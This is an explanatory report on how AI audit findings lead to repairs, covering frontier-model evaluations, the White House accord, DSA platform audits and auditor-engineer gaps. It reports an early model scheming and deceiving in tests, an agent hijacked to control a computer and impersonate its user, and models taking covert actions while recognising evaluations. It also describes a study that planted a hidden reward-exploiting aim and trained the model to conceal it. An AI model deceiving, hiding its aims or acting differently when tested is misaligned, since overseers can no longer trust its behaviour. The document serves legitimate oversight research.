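The hiring company can leave its tool unchanged for six rounds of applicants while it checks a repair, but the developer of a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time) may have replaced the model by then. The developer also has to repair behaviour that no engineer wrote directly, and people use the model for purposes that nobody listed in advance.

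### How outside findings reach developers

Government institutes test some frontier models. In the United States, the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, can evaluate models before and after release under agreements with AI companies, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute does similar work. CAISI has since been renamed CAISSI, and its independence is in some doubt. Its staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

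Independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research also test models, usually under private agreements with the developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal led by the non-profit AVERI, reports that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of this work. Sometimes nobody names the evaluator. Many results appear in the system card, the developer's own description of a model's tests and safeguards, so readers often learn about a finding from the company that has to act on it.

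Some evaluators review a developer's reasoning as well as its model. In 2025, for example, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models would sabotage the company's work. METR agreed that the risk was very low but criticised parts of the argument. A developer can answer such criticism with better evidence, perhaps without changing the model.

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry group, says that outside assessments can complement internal safety processes but do not replace them. This division of labour is sensible, but it leaves the developer to decide what to do about most findings.

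Governments can be more forceful. Fortune (2026) reports that in June 2026 the US government effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market by placing them under export controls, then worked with the company on security before the models became available again. In August the White House declined to publish its framework for evaluating models, so outsiders can't tell what standard a repaired model would have to meet.

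### What the White House accord says about fixing problems

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of checks:

- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, and aim to stop it from hacking other systems.
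- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company remedies any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company remedies the problems they identify.

The accord therefore makes the internal team and the board committee responsible for acting on findings. The four layers don't require the auditor to recommend a repair or check it afterwards. The auditor assesses whether controls are "operating as intended", in the wording quoted by Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). A weak control that works as the company designed it could pass that test.

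The accord also sets no deadline for fixing a problem. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it does not define who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs an audit firm that would benefit from stricter requirements, but the criticism is fair. A developer might dispute a serious vulnerability or press the evaluator to narrow the scope of the assessment. The EU's Digital Services Act requires a platform that rejects a recommendation to explain why in writing, but the accord has no equivalent requirement.

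In December, the companies agreed on dates, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI. By 31 December 2026 they are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026). By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The board committee's deadline is softer, since the companies "will aim to" have it meet by the end of January, in the White House's words, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

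So auditors may arrive before the minimum standards exist. They could give useful advice on the drafts, but might later have to audit controls they helped design, one of the conflicts Desai warns about.

Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way of enforcing the accord, which Trump called "morally binding". Duball also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face. If that report is right, OpenAI already had the warning it needed, and another warning from an audit might not have helped unless someone had the power to make the company respond.

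### Three findings and what followed

In 2025, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. It schemed and deceived so often in the tests that Apollo advised Anthropic not to release that version, even for use inside the company. Anthropic reported in its system card that early versions had been far too willing to obey harmful instructions in the system prompt, the standing instructions for how a model should behave. This was partly because Anthropic had accidentally left out a set of training examples meant to prevent it.

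Anthropic trained the model further and released it in May 2025. In Anthropic's own tests, the final version mostly no longer showed the fault, but Apollo's published results covered only the early version. Anthropic didn't publish how much time passed between Apollo's warning and the release.

The second case was closer to an ordinary software bug. In July 2025 CAISI found two vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which could browse the web and operate a computer for its user. An attacker could have combined them with a trick that hijacked the agent, taken control of the computer it was using, and impersonated the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI reported that it fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day. CAISI had received early access to the product but found these problems in the released version, so OpenAI could not act on the findings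 before release. Neither organisation published a re-test.

In the third case, the same evaluator did test again. Apollo and OpenAI studied "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. OpenAI then trained versions of o3 and o4-mini to reason about rules against such behaviour. Across Apollo's tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. This was a research project on models OpenAI had released months earlier, so the researchers had no launch date to meet.

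These cases suggest that the speed of a fix depends heavily on the kind of fault. Engineers can close a security hole in a day because they know where it is and can tell when the attack stops working. A tendency to deceive has no single location, and passing a few tests doesn't prove that it has gone. The cases don't show how developers usually respond, however, because developers and evaluators chose which ones to publish.

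### Why repair is harder

The health-risk algorithm discussed earlier had one badly chosen prediction target, whereas a frontier model's behaviour can come from its original training text, several later rounds of training, or the instructions and filters around it. Finding that training examples were missing from Claude Opus 4 was relatively lucky, because engineers could add them. Often there is no such omission to find, and engineers have to train the model on more examples of good behaviour and hope this doesn't cause regressions elsewhere.

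Fewer people may also be able to trace a fault through the code. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. The paper quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". AI may help engineers find faults, but somebody still has to judge whether its explanation is right. If a mistake in the training code affects the finished model, the company may have to retrain it.

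Developers also run many versions of a model, including previews for partners, versions adapted for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit of the best-behaved version can mislead people about the rest. Repairing one version also may not fix the others. For example, a new filter on the public chatbot doesn't affect internal versions that run without it, or copies run from stolen weights.

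Brundage and colleagues note that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks. Even if the weights stay the same, the developer may change the system prompt, give the model a new tool or relax a filter. A developer may also be tempted to close a finding because it has retired the model, although the next model may have learned from much of the same data. A better rule would be to close the finding only after the new model has passed the original test.

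Many of these behaviours have no agreed threshold. Deception, for example, has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule, so nobody can look up whether 0.4% is low enough. Brundage and colleagues report that frontier audits still lack generally accepted criteria detailed enough to use. The 0.4% figure also comes from situations designed to tempt the model, so it isn't an estimate of how often the model deceives ordinary users.

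Finally, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. After OpenAI's training against covert actions, the models remarked more often in their reasoning that they might be under evaluation. The researchers manipulated this awareness and found that more of it led to fewer covert actions. Some of the fall in covert actions to 0.4% may therefore have come from the model getting better at spotting tests. The training may still have helped a lot, but repeating the original tests can't show exactly how much.

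### Searching for a planted flaw

If a model can hide a flaw, auditors need a way to check whether their methods would find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic planted a flaw in a model and asked teams of researchers to look for it.

Developers often train a model using a reward model, a second system that scores its answers. Marks and colleagues gave their model invented documents describing 52 odd biases of reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores for including chocolate, even where it didn't belong. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases. It also exploited the other five, which suggests it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from the reward model. They also trained it not to reveal this aim when asked.

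Four teams had three days to find out what was wrong with the model, without knowing its hidden aim or how the researchers had trained it. The three teams that could inspect the weights and the training data all found the aim. They searched the data, probed the model's behaviour, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into parts that people can try to interpret. The fourth team had only black-box access and did not find the aim.

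This failure supports the view that black-box access is a poor basis for diagnosis, but it is only one team's result, and a more skilled or luckier team might have succeeded. The planted flaw was also unusually easy to trace in one respect, because the training data contained documents that described it. A fault that emerged by accident might not be described there. The teams also only had to identify the aim, not remove it.

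### Four levels of assurance

A company could truthfully announce that it has passed an audit after anything from a few weeks of queries to years of inspection. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion. The levels don't rate how safe the company is, so an audit at a high AAL could conclude with great confidence that the company's safeguards are poor.

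| Level | Duration | Access | What the audit could detect | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks | Queries to several versions, with filters on or off; some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious gaps in safeguards | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months | Partial technical access; samples of logs; staff interviews | Negligence; selective reporting of good test results | $1 million or more |
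| AAL-3 | Several years | Full access to all models; continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Inspection of training data, hardware and premises, with little notice | Deliberate deception by the company | Several million dollars a year |

The cost estimates are very uncertain. The proposal recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. When the proposal came out in January 2026, evaluators had already carried out early audits at AAL-1, while AAL-3 looked very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible.

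An AAL-1 auditor would have better access than the unsuccessful team in the planted-flaw experiment, including to the model's written reasoning, but it would still be mostly black-box. The three successful teams had access to both the weights and the training data, which corresponds to the two highest levels. Audits that are practical now may therefore be reasonably good at finding faults but much worse at explaining them.

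Under the proposal, audit reports would include recommendations, and companies could fix problems before the results were published. This gives companies a good reason to act quickly, but the report should still record the original fault so that others know to look for it in the next model.

Each certificate would also list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and would lapse or lose its level after a significant change. A large repair would presumably count as a significant change, so the auditor would have to review the system again. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus yet on how large a change should trigger a new review.

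### Auditing what the engineers understand

Bodkin and colleagues propose auditing the people who build the model. In a "comprehension audit", independent auditors pick a piece of research or engineering, such as a new training dataset, and ask those responsible to explain it without help from AI. The meeting resembles an oral exam, might last 90 minutes, and takes place at short notice so nobody can cram. No single person has to know everything, but for each important aspect at least one person must be able to answer.

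The proposal is unusually specific about what happens next. After the meeting, an audit is in one of six states:

| State | Meaning | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | The team understands the work well enough | None, though auditors may suggest improvements |
| Conditional pass | There is a gap in a less important area | The responsible manager must close it by a deadline |
| Failure | The team doesn't understand something important | Releases that depend on the work stop, and a named executive must fix the problem by a deadline |
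| Unable to assess | The meeting did not take place in time | The same restrictions as for a failure, until the meeting happens |
| Appeal pending | The team or its managers dispute the result | Existing restrictions stay in force unless the problem is fixed or the appeal changes them |
| Remediation verified | The auditors have confirmed the fix | The restrictions end |

After a conditional pass, the manager tells the auditors when the work is done, and the auditors hold a follow-up meeting about the gap, so the company can't close the finding just by announcing a fix. A unit that fails repeatedly can lose its permission to release anything and be forced to withdraw earlier releases. Failures are not supposed to hurt individuals' performance reviews, since staff who feared punishment would have more reason to hide what they didn't know.

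Auditors wouldn't need to examine every project. If a quarter of a company's projects would fail an audit, auditing 17 at random would give a 99% chance of catching at least one. If only 5% would fail, 17 audits would give a 58% chance, and it would take 90 to reach 99%. Bodkin and colleagues therefore want auditors to choose some projects at random and others because of warning signs, such as large amounts of AI-written code with little human review.

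There is some evidence that human reviewers in open-source AI projects are paying less attention to code changes. By June 2026, they were writing fewer comments per thousand lines than in early 2024, before AI agents were common. They wrote 36% as many on changes that showed signs of AI use and 46% as many on other changes. The drop may partly reflect longer or more repetitive code, and open-source projects may differ from the leading companies.

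An engineer who understands the training process is more likely to notice a missing dataset, like the one whose absence led to Claude Opus 4's early behaviour. But the proposal doesn't expect staff to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour beyond what the industry generally understands. That is reasonable, because nobody could pass otherwise. However, a team could pass without knowing how to repair a model that deceives people.

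Nobody has tried a comprehension audit at a frontier developer. Bodkin and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot in which the company reviews and responds to problems but faces no binding restrictions. A pilot like this would help refine the grading, but it couldn't show whether managers would stop an important release.

### Cost, secrecy and speed

Developers object to deeper audits mostly on grounds of cost, secrecy and speed. Cost is probably the weakest objection for the largest companies. A developer that bought an AAL-1 audit every month would spend between $3.6 million and $7.2 million a year, roughly what Brundage and colleagues expect continuous oversight to cost. These companies may find it harder to spare the time of the few engineers who know the system. Desai says that expensive audits could shut out smaller developers, and argues that requirements should depend on the risk.

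Secrecy is a more serious concern. At least two frontier companies have already had research secrets stolen, according to Brundage and colleagues, and an auditor with access to the weights is another person a thief could target. Companies that share an auditor may also worry about leaks to competitors. Proposed safeguards include having auditors work on site or on monitored devices, and giving the board the full report while the public gets a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested a more technical solution that protects both the model and the auditor's questions during a test, but they tried it only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

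Auditors also have information to protect. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to look at test questions or train on them without the auditor's consent, so that the questions can be used again in a re-test. But engineers can't easily diagnose a failure they aren't allowed to see. To help them, an auditor could share some of the failed cases and keep similar ones for the re-test.

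The hardest objection to answer is that an audit lasting months can't keep up with a model that changes every few weeks. Auditors embedded in the company could follow changes as they happened instead of starting again with each release. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, according to Bodkin and colleagues. Even with that access, a company that stops a release to fix a problem may fall behind competitors that don't. Bodkin and colleagues think the strongest protection against that pressure is an outside mandate that binds all the competing companies.

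## Why do auditors and engineers misunderstand each other?

Auditors and engineers may misunderstand each other even when they work in the same company and can talk every day. The two professions test systems in different ways, give familiar words different meanings and trust different kinds of evidence. Each may also have reasons to withhold information from the other. In many audits they hardly work together. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviewed audits of how the parts of AI systems fit together and found that developers of the audited system took part in only 46.6% of them.

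### Checking controls or watching behaviour

The difference in method is easiest to see in the platform audits that the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík et al., 2026) compares the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. EY audited the first three and KPMG audited TikTok. Both firms followed ISAE 3000, an international standard that accountants use to check things other than past financial accounts. Auditors who follow it inspect documents, settings or samples of code, question managers, watch staff carry out a procedure, ask third parties for confirmation, or repeat a procedure themselves.

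AI auditors use techniques from financial auditing. If a company's payment system requires two managers to approve a payment today, it will probably still do so tomorrow. But a recommender system keeps learning from its users, so its behaviour can change by next week even if nobody edits a setting.

The auditors also tested the same legal duties in quite different ways:

| Duty | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
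|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the platform recommends content | Compared recommendations before and after changing the options | Checked that the options existed and were easy to reach | Could not get enough evidence that the options had worked throughout the period |
| Don't use profiling to show ads to known minors | Reported that YouTube sorted minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy" | Accepted the age that users had stated; Meta showed no ads to those it identified as minors | Left age detection unexamined because the European Commission was investigating |
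| Don't target ads by profiling people on sensitive data, such as their health | Checked that advertisers could choose only from an approved list | Relied on contracts that made others responsible for the data | Tested whether the system blocked ads with banned keywords |

EY's check of Facebook's menu could not show whether the options did anything. Campaign groups had complained that Facebook and Instagram's option to turn off profiling was "non-sticky", meaning it didn't stay selected. Holznagel points out that EY did not mention this as a problem. An engineer who read the audit would learn that the menu worked, but not that a user's setting might be gone the next day.

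KPMG was more open about what it didn't know, but this could also confuse an engineer. Solarova and colleagues found that TikTok received negative conclusions where KPMG admitted it could not test something, while YouTube received positive ones based on claims without published statistics. TikTok's engineers might respond to such a negative conclusion by changing the recommender, when the right fix might have been to keep better records, since KPMG had lacked evidence about past changes to it.

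Solarova and colleagues would add tests with simulated users. To check whether a platform profiles minors, they would set up accounts for users aged 14–17 and others for users aged 18–25, with the same mix of interests, genders and countries in both groups. Each account would watch videos on a topic such as gaming or fitness, then use the platform for up to an hour a day for 20 days. The auditor would count the ads that matched each account's interests. If the share of matching ads was not significantly lower for minors than for adults, Solarova and colleagues would conclude that the platform was profiling minors.

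The accounts are a good idea, but that conclusion doesn't follow. With too few accounts, the difference might not be significant even if the platform had stopped profiling minors. A platform could also profile minors less than adults and still break the law. A better test would compare minors who like gaming with minors who like fitness, and have both groups watch the same videos while the auditor counts the ads. If each group still saw more ads for its own interest, the platform would have to explain why.

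Solarova and colleagues acknowledge that simulated accounts have other limits. The accounts take a lot of technical work, behave artificially, and often produce results that other researchers can't reproduce. They also can't test a company's security or governance, which conventional auditors can. But simulated accounts can catch faults that an inspection of documents or menus would miss. In one earlier study, TikTok explained 34% of its recommendations to certain accounts with the words "You commented on similar videos", although those accounts had never commented on anything. An auditor who only checked that TikTok gave users an explanation would have missed the error.

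The published reports may make the auditors look less thorough than they were, because the confidential versions can include more detail about the tests. Engineers at the audited company may be able to read that detail, but outside engineers can't.

### Familiar words with different meanings

Auditors ask whether a departure from the rules is "material", which in a DSA audit means big enough to change the conclusion. Engineers more often ask whether a difference is "significant", meaning unlikely to appear by chance. A difference can easily be one without being the other.

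Suppose an auditor tolerates errors in up to 5% of a platform's replies to complaints. The engineers compare two versions of the reply software on a million complaints each and find that the error rate has risen from 2.00% to 2.05%. The increase is statistically significant, but the auditor would have no reason to call it material. Suppose instead that the auditor reads 30 replies and finds errors in two, as EY did in Google's second audit. The sample's error rate is 6.7%, which is above the auditor's limit, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 22%, so an engineer could fairly object that the true rate may be below 5%.

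"Reasonable assurance" and "confidence interval" are easy to confuse. An auditor who gives reasonable assurance has high but not absolute confidence in a conclusion. The auditor reaches it by judging all the evidence, including interviews and documents, and does not calculate a percentage. A 95% confidence interval is calculated, but it usually allows only for chance in sampling. A large random sample from the wrong database would give a narrow interval around a wrong answer.

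Assurance may also cover less than an engineer expects. In its report on YouTube, EY wrote that it gave no assurance on "the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". Holznagel found similar statements from KPMG and Deloitte. Someone who read only the positive conclusions about recommendations could easily think EY had vouched for the recommender.

"Discrimination" and "bias" cause a different kind of trouble, because engineers also use both words in technical senses unrelated to unfairness. US employment law has long treated some unequal outcomes as discrimination even if nobody intended them. In machine learning, discrimination can mean how well a model tells two kinds of case apart, so more of it is better. Statisticians call an estimate biased if it is wrong on average in one direction. The health-risk algorithm discussed earlier was almost unbiased in this sense,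 since it predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients, yet it underestimated how ill Black patients were. An engineer who answered a finding of discrimination with those cost figures would be correct about costs but would not have addressed that underestimate.

European data protection law adds to the confusion. In the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), "accuracy" means that the information a company holds about a person is correct, whereas engineers usually use the word for how often a model's predictions are right. Even "delete this person's data" is ambiguous. *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (Wang, Groth and colleagues, 2026) notes that deletion often fails to reach temporary copies, old training sets and variables calculated from the original data. A lawyer may assume that the instruction covers all of these, while an engineer may delete only one row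 from a database.

An audit report may give engineers little information to work with. In its audit of YouTube, for example, EY reported that it had "validated with reasonable accuracy that it properly categorizes minors and adults", based on various data sources. According to Solarova and colleagues, EY published neither the method nor any accuracy figures.

An engineer would want to know how often the system mistook minors for adults, and adults for minors. The first mistake could expose a child to illegal profiling, while the second mainly costs YouTube advertising revenue. A single accuracy figure wouldn't be enough, because if 10% of users were minors, a system that called everyone an adult would be 90% accurate. The engineer would also need to know how EY had established people's real ages, and whether the system did worse for 17-year-olds or in particular countries. Without these details,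 an engineer who updated the system a month later could not use EY's result to tell whether the update had made it better or worse.

EY limited its role in interpreting the law, at least at Meta. Under their contract, EY would give no opinions on legal interpretation, and EY's report made Meta responsible for "defining ambiguous terms". Holznagel found no place in the Facebook audit where EY gave its own reading of the DSA. FTI's audit of X was more useful in this respect. To decide whether X's terms and conditions were intelligible, FTI applied specific readability tests and said what score it expected, so an engineer or editor could run the same tests on a new draft.

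Several people interviewed for *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) described a "culture or communications gap" between legal and compliance staff and engineers. Developers in *To Copilot and Beyond* (2026) wanted AI tools that would turn policies into steps they could follow, then restate the results in a form auditors could read.

### What each side accepts as evidence

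People who agree on terms may still disagree about what counts as proof. Deng, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice*, interviewed 12 practitioners at nine technology companies, all of whom had asked users to look for harmful behaviour in their companies' AI products. Seven had trouble getting usable insights from the users' reports, and all 12 needed clear numbers to persuade managers and colleagues.

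One practitioner couldn't tell developers what percentage of users thought a recommendation was bad, and could offer only "a complex story". A product manager called this "distracting and counterproductive". But the percentage the developers wanted might have hidden the problem. If one user out of 40 finds a sentence offensive, it will pass a majority vote, even if that user is the only one from the group it insults. Another practitioner said her team couldn't think of a solution until it knew why users found a recommendation stereotypical.

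A technical lead said that data scientists' graphs about bias did not seem like a "tangible risk" to business owners, who responded much better to accounts of users' bad experiences. An audit report may therefore need to include both the rate at which a problem occurs, for engineers, and an account of what happened to a customer, for executives.

These interviews took place before most companies had products built on large language models, and the practitioners all worked in the United States and cared a lot about harmful AI. More recent studies suggest that the difficulty has lasted. Wang and colleagues interviewed 14 people in the EU between April and December 2025, four of them in legal or compliance jobs at audit firms. They found persistent gaps between legal principles and engineers' daily work, and an unclear division of responsibilities between technical and legal teams. Engineers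 wanted to know which checks and records would count as sufficient evidence. Companies also tended to improve their data in reaction to audits, which may leave engineers guessing what the next auditor will ask for.

In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) showed four practitioners audit results for a shopping chatbot. The practitioners wanted success rates for different kinds of attack, as well as details of what the auditors had tested and how they had found each failure. One asked whether her team could replay a successful attack under the same conditions after a fix. Another asked whether the failures came from the model or from a missing moderation filter, since these would need different repairs.

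The four also disagreed about what was urgent. One began with the most common failures and another with the most severe. A third said her team would escalate privacy, fairness and policy failures however rare they were. A list sorted by frequency could therefore put the finding that one team would have acted on first near the bottom, though four people are too few to show what most companies want.

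Auditors have trouble with engineers' evidence too. Ojewale and colleagues interviewed 35 audit practitioners. One, at a government agency, said 90% of the work was figuring out what the tables and columns in a dataset meant and how they fitted together. An engineer who built the database could probably have explained much of it in an afternoon.

Few audit tools help auditors explain their findings. By September 2023, Ojewale and colleagues had collected 390 audit tools, including more than 100 for analysing how systems perform. Only two were for communicating the results, and both displayed datasets. Auditors can write a clear report without special software, but the imbalance suggests that toolmakers have paid far more attention to producing findings than to explaining them.

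### Reasons to hold something back

Some auditors believe they aren't allowed to explain how to fix a problem. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 people involved in audits under New York City's hiring law, which requires an independent auditor but barely defines independence. Two interviewees thought an independent auditor could not advise on fixes, so they refused to call themselves auditors and sold advice instead, which they also found more lucrative. Others audited a company and suggested ways to reduce the bias they found.

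An auditor who refuses to advise avoids the conflict of interest described earlier, but the engineers may then have to work out for themselves something the auditor already suspects. One interviewee argued that working closely with clients had improved the audits, because it led the clients to manage their data better.

Secrecy can keep auditors and engineers apart before an audit produces any findings. The New York law requires employers to get the audit, but the software vendors often hold the data. Two auditors said non-disclosure agreements between employers and vendors had kept them from getting what they needed, and a third had to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor. In such cases the auditor may never speak to the engineers who built the tool.

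Legal privilege, which can keep a company's communications with its lawyers out of court, may also limit what engineers learn. In ABA Journal's *Beyond the Hype*, two lawyers whose firm audits AI systems advise companies to put lawyers in charge of audits so that staff can look for problems without worrying that their early guesses will become evidence in a lawsuit. The firm typically writes a detailed, usually privileged analysis for the client and a short summary for outsiders.

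Legal privilege is a sensible way to encourage a nervous company to investigate itself. But a company afraid of losing privilege may show the full analysis to very few people, possibly excluding the engineers who have to make the repair. The two lawyers had seen "more than a few" audits whose recommended fixes never reached the technical teams. They attribute this to poor communication and don't blame privilege. Their firm sells privileged audits, so they have little reason to look for a connection, but their account contains no evidence of one.

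The same lawyers often found data scientists and company lawyers deadlocked over data. The company lawyers wanted to protect privacy by collecting less information about race or ethnicity, but the data scientists needed that information to test for bias. Data scientists also tried new methods of removing bias, which might not satisfy a regulator because no court or regulator had yet accepted them. A legal team can therefore reject an engineer's repair even if it works.

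Outside auditors also have legal worries. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who were studying its advertising with data donated by users. Some auditors interviewed by Ojewale and colleagues feared prosecution under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act if they collected data in ways that broke a website's terms of service. Platforms that offer access often require auditors to explain in advance what they want to study. An auditor who fears that the company will interfere with the test has good reason to say as little as possible, even though the company's engineers could have pointed out mistakes in the test's design.

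Money can also influence what auditors say. One auditor told Ojewale and colleagues that the people companies let in are usually "willing to say nice things" about the technology. A company can replace an auditor it finds too critical, though X's change of auditor may have had other causes. An auditor who hopes to be hired again has a reason to write vaguely, even when being blunt would help the engineers more.

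Engineers have releases to finish. The first platform audits covered August 2023 to June 2024, and the companies published them late in 2024. By then, a fault from the first month was more than a year old, and the engineers might have replaced the software that caused it. Engineers see an auditor's questions about the old version as a distraction from the new one, but the auditor has to ask them because the law requires a conclusion about the whole period.

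### Are companies confused or unwilling?

A sceptic might say that companies understand their auditors but don't want to spend the money, and there is good evidence for this. Eight of the 12 practitioners in Deng and colleagues' study said that companies would prioritise problems raised by certain users over those raised by others. One said it was "all about" users' "yelling power". Six worried about bad publicity, and one reported that business teams sometimes ignored findings from people outside the product's target audience. In an earlier survey of audit practitioners, cited by Ojewale and colleagues, over 65% said that they lacked a commitment from audited organisations to fix problems within a set time, which better explanations wouldn't solve.

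But some apparent unwillingness looks more like confusion about statistics, although the confusion is also convenient for the clients. An auditor in New York had clients who didn't collect data on ethnicity or gender and believed that this made bias impossible. Another client had no data on gender and assumed a 50/50 split because that was roughly the split in the national population.

Other behaviour fits either explanation. One auditor compared clients' reactions to the stages of grief, starting with denial: "we must have given you the wrong data". That could be an excuse, but a competent engineer would also check the data first after a surprising result. Another auditor's clients were "frugal" with their data until the first results suggested a problem, and then gave full access. They may not have seen the point of the audit at first, or they may have hoped that a small sample would be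 enough to pass.

Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026), in *Engaged AI Governance*, studied a startup with about ten developers and related staff, who discussed 14 requirements drawn from the EU AI Act. The developers prioritized requirements that helped users or their own work, and saw those meant for verification as box-ticking, which an auditor might take for resistance to oversight. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos suggest that developers are likely to treat such rules superficially unless they understand how following them improves the system or protects users. But the company's products did not count as high-risk under the Act, so the developers had little legal reason to care. Jarvers was also the company's AI governance officer, so colleagues may have been polite about rules he wanted them to follow.

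Looking at which findings a company fixes would help to separate the two explanations. The easiest cases to interpret would be clear findings that are expensive to fix and unclear findings that are cheap to fix:

| Finding | If the main problem is misunderstanding | If the main problem is unwillingness |
|---|---|---|
| Clear and cheap to fix | The company fixes it | The company fixes it |
| Clear but expensive to fix | The company fixes it | The company delays or refuses |
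| Unclear but cheap to fix | The company does nothing, or fixes the wrong thing | The company asks what the auditor meant, then fixes it |
| Unclear and expensive to fix | The company does nothing, or fixes the wrong thing | The company delays or refuses |

Even this comparison would need care, because a company may leave an expensive problem alone if its engineers don't know how to fix it or if it disagrees with the auditor. For example, X's refusal to email advertisers about restrictions was not a misunderstanding, since X explained why it thought its existing notices were enough.

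A fairer test would change one thing at a time. An auditor could give some teams only a finding, and similar teams the same finding with failed cases, error rates and a test they could run themselves. If the second group fixed many more problems, misunderstanding was probably holding the first group back. If both groups did little until a regulator set a deadline, then acted without further explanation, the sceptic would have the better case. The interviews can't settle this because they record what people say about audits, not which findings led to repairs.

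Internal messages could show whether a company misunderstood a finding or chose not to act on it. Engineers who ask the auditor what a finding means, or who test the wrong component, are probably confused, but managers who describe the problem correctly and then decide that fixing it isn't worth the cost have understood it. A company that has put its lawyers in charge of the audit may be able to keep many of these messages private.

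## Which practices help auditors and engineers work together?

Auditors and engineers can avoid many misunderstandings by agreeing on the terms of an audit in writing, following one process, and writing findings that an engineer can test. The evidence for these practices is thin, and most of it comes from single cases or from people arguing for their own proposals. One experiment with 71 auditors measured how well they found faults but didn't track any repairs.

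### Agree the terms before the audit

The startup pymetrics screened job applicants for employers. Applicants played 12 short games, and a model compared their play with that of the employer's best staff. The company promised that every model it released would satisfy the four-fifths rule, and in 2020 it paid for researchers at Northeastern University to check this. In *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues call this a "cooperative audit" because outsiders did the testing but the company gave them access and technical help.

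The university and the company signed a contract in March 2020, before the audit began. Between them, the contract and related agreements settled several things that auditors and companies often argue about later:

- The criterion was the four-fifths rule, and the metric was the lowest group's impact ratio. The auditors agreed not to question either choice.
- The scope was pymetrics' method of training and testing models for its game-based product.
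- The auditors got source code, internal documents and the data from one complete client project. They worked on a virtual machine that pymetrics had set up, so that no code could leak.
- If they found a problem, pymetrics had 30 days to fix it before they could discuss it in public.
- The company could review the auditors' documents, but the auditors had the final say over the text.

The auditors also spent a day with pymetrics' staff, learning how the company built its models. An outside auditor might need weeks to work out the same things from the code.

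They then tried to get a biased model past the company's checks by manipulating the training data in ways a dishonest client could. Such a client might, for example, have one employee play the games 50 times and pass the results off as those of 50 people. Either the checks caught the biased model or the training process removed the bias.

Wilson and colleagues did find that nothing in the software stopped a data scientist from releasing a model without testing it for bias. The company relied instead on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist. They considered these safeguards reasonable, though a stricter auditor might have asked for an automatic check as well.

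The pymetrics case shows that a company and its auditors can agree on a criterion in advance and keep to it. Wilson and colleagues attribute much of the audit's success to pymetrics having already written down practices that someone could check. Because pymetrics passed, the case doesn't show whether a 30-day deadline leads to good repairs.

Agreeing on the scope also means agreeing on what to leave out. The auditors did not examine whether the games predict how well people do a job, or whether the models disadvantaged combined groups such as Asian women. Pymetrics had been interested in combined groups, but worried that choosing a less accurate model to meet a standard regulators didn't recognise could lead to legal disputes. Passing the audit therefore means something much narrower than it sounds, and readers need to see the criteria to interpret the result.

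In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), Lam, Lange and colleagues propose making the criteria public for this reason. They also want each criterion to be specific enough for an auditor to reach a clear conclusion from the available evidence. They worked with the audit firm BABL AI and have used their framework for bias audits in New York, so it is workable, but they don't report whether it led to more repairs. More recently, the employment agency Barcelona Activa cooperated with the fairness audit *Applied and Filtered* (2026).

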